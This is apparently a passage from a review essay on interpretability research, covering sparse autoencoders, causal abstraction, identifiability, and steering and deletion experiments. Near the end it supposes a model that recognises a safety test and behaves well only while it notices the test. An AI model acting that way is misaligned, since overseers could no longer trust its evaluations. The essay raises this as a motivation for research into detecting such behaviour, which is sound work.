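W and D are matrices, b is a list of constants, and σ sets most of the features to zero. Training minimises the error in the rebuilt activations plus a penalty on the total size of the features. Public autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B have 16,384 features per layer, about seven for each activation. People usually name a feature after the kind of text that activates it most. Each column of D is a direction in the space of activations, so researchers can steer the model by increasing a feature's value and passing the resulting activations to the next layer.

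A low training loss doesn't make the features unique. Dhor and Chen (2026), in *Intrinsic Structure*, note that autoencoders with different random seeds or widths find materially different features in the same activations. They attribute this to the training objective, which covers one layer at a time and doesn't account for how later layers use that layer's activations.

Geiger and colleagues' interchange interventions instead test whether a model implements a proposed algorithm. Suppose a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and correctly continues with "Juana". One possible algorithm has a variable that records whether the giver was named first or second, and outputs the other name. To test it, we run the model on this sentence but replace part of its activations with their values from a sentence in which the person named first is the giver.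 If that part holds the algorithm's variable, the model should now answer "Kristi". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the model's answer matches the algorithm's. If they always match, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the model, at least for the swaps tested.

### Why might next-word prediction recover concepts?

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to explain mathematically why a network that learned only to predict words would contain human concepts. They assume that a set of discrete concepts c, with any causal graph among them, generates both the text so far, x, and the next token, y:

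p(x, y) = Σ_c p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

A language model makes the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is its final representation of the text and g(y) is a list of weights for the token. If the model predicts perfectly, they conclude that

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability, given the text, of every combination of concept values, and A and b are the same for every text. The representation would then be a linear mixture of these log-probabilities.

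The proof compares two tokens, y₁ and y₀. Dividing one token's probability by the other's cancels the factor that makes all the probabilities add up to one. The logarithm of this ratio is f(x) · (g(y₁) − g(y₀)), which is linear in the representation f(x). The proof requires enough tokens with sufficiently different weights g(y) to cover every dimension of f(x), and the text must almost determine the concepts. It also requires that, for the tokens it compares, knowing which one comes next hardly changes the probabilities of the concepts.

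This last assumption undermines the result. Suppose half of all texts are about a hot bar and half about a cold one, and "red" and "grey" are equally common next words. When the next word is "red", the text is about a hot bar 80% of the time, and when it is "grey", 20% of the time. If the text makes a hot bar 99% likely, the log odds of "red" against "grey" are 1.35. At 99.9% they are 1.38, and they can never exceed ln 4, or 1.39. Over the same range, the log odds of a hot bar rise from 4.6 to 6.9, so the representation can't track them linearly.

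The assumption excludes this case by requiring the 80% and 20% to be much closer together. With 51% and 49%, and a text that makes a hot bar 99% certain, the formula without its error term gives log odds of 0.092 for the two words, while the correct value is 0.039. The error shrinks as the percentages approach each other, but so do the log odds that the formula is meant to describe. The argument explains why a good predictor's representation should contain information about concepts, but it is a weak reason to expect that representation to be a linear mixture of their log-probabilities.

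Liu, Gong and colleagues also looked for linear structure in real models, using 27 counterfactual pairs that each differ in one two-valued concept. For each concept, they calculated the difference between the two representations and trained a linear classifier. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier's weights aligned much more closely with its own concept's difference than with those of other concepts. But they trained the classifiers on the same pairs they used to calculate the differences, so some of this agreement results from the shared data.

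*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the mixture has one entry for each value of each concept instead of one for each combination of values. For 20 two-valued concepts, that means 40 entries instead of about a million. This version still assumes that the next token carries little information about the concepts, so it has the same weakness.

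Even if the theorem held, it would give a guarantee only up to an affine transformation. A probe trained with labels could find a concept, but no single coordinate would have a meaning. To separate the mixed concepts without labels, Liu, Gao and colleagues assume that only a few concept values are probable in any one text. A sparse autoencoder treats a value of zero as "inactive", but a log-probability of zero means certainty, so they apply the sparsity penalty to the probabilities instead. They report advantages over sparse autoencoders, including in a comparison on 113 datasets, but acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit the same representation equally well.

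### Learning from pairs of texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, assume from the start that the model encodes concepts linearly, and use pairs of texts to separate them. In one of their examples, the descriptions of two spectacle frames differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but both frames are round. If z = Ac, where z is the model's representation and c lists the concepts, then the difference between two texts is

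z̃ − z = A(c̃ − c)

Concepts that stayed the same within a pair cancel out in the difference. A sparse shift autoencoder learns to reconstruct these differences from as few changes as possible. It doesn't need labels for which concepts changed or how many changed in each pair.

To see why this can separate concepts, suppose that a third of the pairs change only sentiment, a third change only formality, and a third change both. If the coordinates are the true concepts, an average of 1.33 coordinates change per pair. If the learner replaced formality with the sum of sentiment and formality, every pair that changed only sentiment would change both coordinates, and the average would rise to 1.67. If every pair changed both concepts, both sets of coordinates would be equally sparse, so sparsity could not distinguish them.

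Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, the best solution recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale. Among the pairs in which any one concept stays fixed, each of the others must change at least once. The changing concepts must have linearly independent directions in the model, so there can't be more of them than activations. The learner's limit on the average number of changes must equal the true average, which nobody knows for real text. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Read literally, this last condition excludes a concept such as tense if it has only two values.

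### Steering one concept and moving several

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether features behave like separate variables. The researchers used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They repeated some sentences to control how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, a very small research model, without changing the models themselves.

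The features looked well separated when judged by correlations and predictions. Most helped predict only one concept, and together they contained nearly all the information about the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them before its accuracy stopped improving. Linear probes matched the concepts better than any autoencoder until the correlation between the two chosen concept values reached about 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders and Top-K autoencoders (which keep only the k most active features) did best among the methods that don't use labels.

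Mueller and colleagues then steered. For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest value in the training data. A probe on the model's final layer measured how far the log odds of every concept value moved. They defined a feature's selectivity as

|change in its own concept value| / Σ |change in each value of the other concepts|

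They also calculated each concept value's independence, which divides the effect of its own feature by the total effect that the other concepts' features have on it. Either score is 1 when the intended effect is as large as all the unintended effects together. These are the average scores, where "ReLU" is the standard design of autoencoder:

| Autoencoder | Correlation in training data | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Gemma |
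|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended changes, summed over seven to nine other concept values, total four times the intended change, so the average unintended change is about half the intended one. Some features did much better than average, with selectivity as high as 1.29. Raising the correlation in the training data had no consistent effect. Sparse shift autoencoders, the only ones in the table with an identifiability guarantee, were less selective on average than Top-K autoencoders in all four comparisons. Their guarantee covers recovering what differs between texts, so it doesn't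 extend to what the model does when someone changes a feature.

One possible explanation was that features interfere with one another. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The two matched almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00. For example, if a "science" feature raises the log odds of positive sentiment by 1 and a "positive" feature raises them by 2, steering both raises them by about 3. The science feature still changes sentiment, even though its effect barely depends on the other feature.

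Overlapping directions would not be good evidence that two features interfere. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) measures the interaction of two features by multiplying the overlap of their directions by the average product of their activities. By this measure, two features that are never active together don't interact, even if their directions are very similar.

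Low selectivity doesn't prove that the features are the wrong variables, because changing a causal variable should also change its effects. In the original metal bar, raising the temperature by one unit raises the glow by three, so a coordinate that held exactly the temperature would have a selectivity of only 0.33. A coordinate for glow would have no unintended effect, because changing the glow doesn't change the temperature. A model might likewise have learned that scientific writing is less emotional. To tell such effects from features that mix concepts, we would need to know which concepts should affect which others. Effects in both directions between the same two concepts would be harder to explain this way, because an ordinary causal graph has no loops.

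The steering was also extreme. Steering at five times a feature's highest training value may push the model into states that no text produces. The researchers measured the effects with a probe, so the scores don't directly show how the model's writing would change.

### What happens when a feature is deleted?

Deleting a feature is a less drastic intervention, and it tests whether the model relies on that feature. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that respond to a single word and its variants, which leaves little doubt about what each feature detects. They set these features to zero at every layer of several models. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, autoencoder and layer, deletion significantly lowered the model's logit for that word, the score the model turns into a probability.

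Many of the effects were small. More than half of the features stood for ordinary nouns, and deleting one of these lowered its word's logit by 0.063 on average, which would reduce the word's odds by about 6% if nothing else changed. For numbers and digits, the average drop was 0.522, which would reduce the odds by about 41%. These features are necessary in the sense that deleting one lowers its word's logit, but in most cases the model could still produce the word.

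The results also depended on which family of autoencoders the features came from. With LlamaScope, a public collection of autoencoders for Llama models, the word returned to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, so the rest of the network could apparently compensate for the deletion. Cho and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the autoencoders were trained differently. The result of deleting a feature from one autoencoder may therefore not hold for a feature with the same name from another.

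Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, deleted the same feature in many different texts and compared how the scores of all possible next words changed. Few features in Gemma-2-2B changed the scores in one consistent direction. The effects of features for facts, such as which country a city is in, more often varied along a few directions. The effects of features for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, were mostly scattered.

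This makes the features poor tools for steering, but they can still be causal variables. If a feature means "repeat the word that followed last time", deleting it should lower the score of "enlarged" in one text and of a different word in another. Its effect is consistent when we describe it as copying, and looks scattered only when we list the affected words.

Dhor and Chen look for quantities that don't depend on an autoencoder. They treat a network's layers as successive moments in time and fit a linear rule that maps the values of chosen functions of the activations at one layer to their values at the next. If the values at one layer are enough to determine those at the next, the rule's eigenvalues, which measure how fast different patterns grow or fade, are the same in any coordinates. They prove that, under certain assumptions, these eigenvalues are identifiable, with an error that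 shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

A person can't read the eigenvalues as labels. On the task with the two names, the corresponding patterns predicted the effects of deletions better than random directions did, but worse than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Dhor and Chen conclude that what is identifiable in a network is not necessarily legible.

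### Can any network be matched to any algorithm?

Interchange interventions seem to offer variables that are both readable and causal, because a person proposes a legible algorithm and then tests it by changing the network. But the algorithm's variables may not each correspond to a separate activation, so researchers first apply an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap the value of one coordinate between two inputs and convert back. They usually restrict the map to rotations or other linear functions, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

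Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task. Besides solving the task, the network has to meet these conditions:

- Its possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer could produce any of the possible outputs, given suitable activations.
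- It has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

The result is less surprising given what an unrestricted map could do. It could recover the whole input from the activations and look up the value of the algorithm's variable for that input. After a swap, it could set the activations to whatever makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map would then be carrying out the algorithm's computation, with the network only outputting the answer.

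The theorem doesn't establish that such a map can be learned from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used the task with the two names and Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. With a flexible nonlinear map, interchange accuracy was perfect even for untrained models with random weights. For the 410-million-parameter model, a complex enough map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. With linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and was close to perfect only at the end of training.

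They also trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of inputs were alike in being equal or unequal. With linear maps, the intermediate answers seemed easier to find in earlier layers than in the last. With nonlinear maps, they were equally easy to find in every layer, so their apparent location depended on the map. One algorithm, which just copies the first input, stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the nonlinear map. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small, and that a match can exist without being easy to learn.

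The problem resembles Jørgensen and colleagues' objection that any causal model passes if we decide which action counts as which intervention after seeing the result. Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but only by assuming that the network stores information linearly. Some concepts don't seem to fit that assumption, such as the days of the week, which appear to lie on a circle in some models. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. Running the same map on a network with random weights is at least a useful check, because a high score there can't reflect anything the network has learned.

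### What each kind of evidence supports

Since a successful intervention can mean so little, it matters how researchers word their conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply the distinction between associational, interventional and counterfactual questions to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | What they may conclude | What they may not conclude |
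|---|---|---|---|
| Associational | Predict refusals from a layer's activations | That layer contains information about refusal | The layer computes refusal |
| Interventional | Change the activations and count refusals | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will resist new attacks |
| Counterfactual | Find the change that would have made the model refuse one particular request | The change would have worked for that request | It would work for other requests |

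The middle row covers most steering and deletion experiments. If adding a direction makes a model refuse more often, that direction gives some control over refusal, but it may also affect other concepts, and other directions may increase refusal too. LlamaScope's features illustrate the reverse problem. Deleting a part of the network can change an output little even when that part contributes to it, because another part takes over.

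Joshi, Mueller and colleagues think counterfactual claims about models are largely impossible to verify without carefully controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about activations. Researchers can't observe a metal bar at two temperatures at once, but they can run a language model on the same request with and without a change to its activations, keeping any random choices the same. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder to verify. To find out what the model would have done if it had represented the request as harmful, researchers need to know which change to the activations amounts to representing it that way.

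A pilot study examined 186 claims in 50 papers about the internal workings of models. It compared the kind of evidence each claim's method could provide with the kind its wording seemed to require. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, researchers might show that a probe can predict a concept and then write that the model "encodes" it.

The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes". Many researchers use the word to mean only that a probe can recover the concept, and in that sense they haven't overstated their findings. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept this. They describe the gaps as potential and attribute them to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings. The study is therefore better evidence that the vocabulary is ambiguous than that half of the claims are wrong.

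They also point out that different uses need different guarantees. An affine guarantee is enough to classify texts by a concept. Steering requires identifying at least a block of coordinates that belongs to the concept, and editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinate.

### Does it matter, if the method works?

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how a Google DeepMind team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can test now and which resemble what they eventually want to do. They recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail.

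The case for this is strong when an experiment answers the practical question by itself. Suppose a model behaves well in a safety test, and the testers suspect it has recognised the test. If they steer it so that it no longer seems to notice and it then misbehaves, they have learned something important, whether or not they found the model's only variable for "this is a test". In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda names Anthropic's work on this kind of awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on his thinking.

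Proxy tasks can also reveal failures that don't show up in an autoencoder's training loss, since low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, simple probes usually found the known concepts better than autoencoders did.

The approach also allows for exploratory projects driven by curiosity. Google DeepMind thinks these can be very effective, but warns that researchers can get lost in them. It recommends starting in a setting that is likely to be useful, limiting the time spent exploring, and then checking the results on a proxy task.

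One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that people can rarely foresee how a major discovery will be useful, and imagines Newton or Darwin considering only plans they expected to work within ten years. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues object more specifically that success on a proxy task shows a method will work elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question, and probes on autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data. Researchers can use identifiability theory to work out beforehand what to check. For example, if sentiment and topic always changed together in the training pairs, we should expect a "sentiment" feature to fail on texts where the two vary independently.

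A pragmatic researcher could reply that the proxy task should include such texts. That works for changes that people think of and can test, but not when the real conditions can't be reproduced, as when developers want to know how a monitor will perform on a more capable model they haven't built yet. The theory is useful in such cases only if its assumptions hold there too, and developers can't test whether an unbuilt model will encode its concepts linearly.
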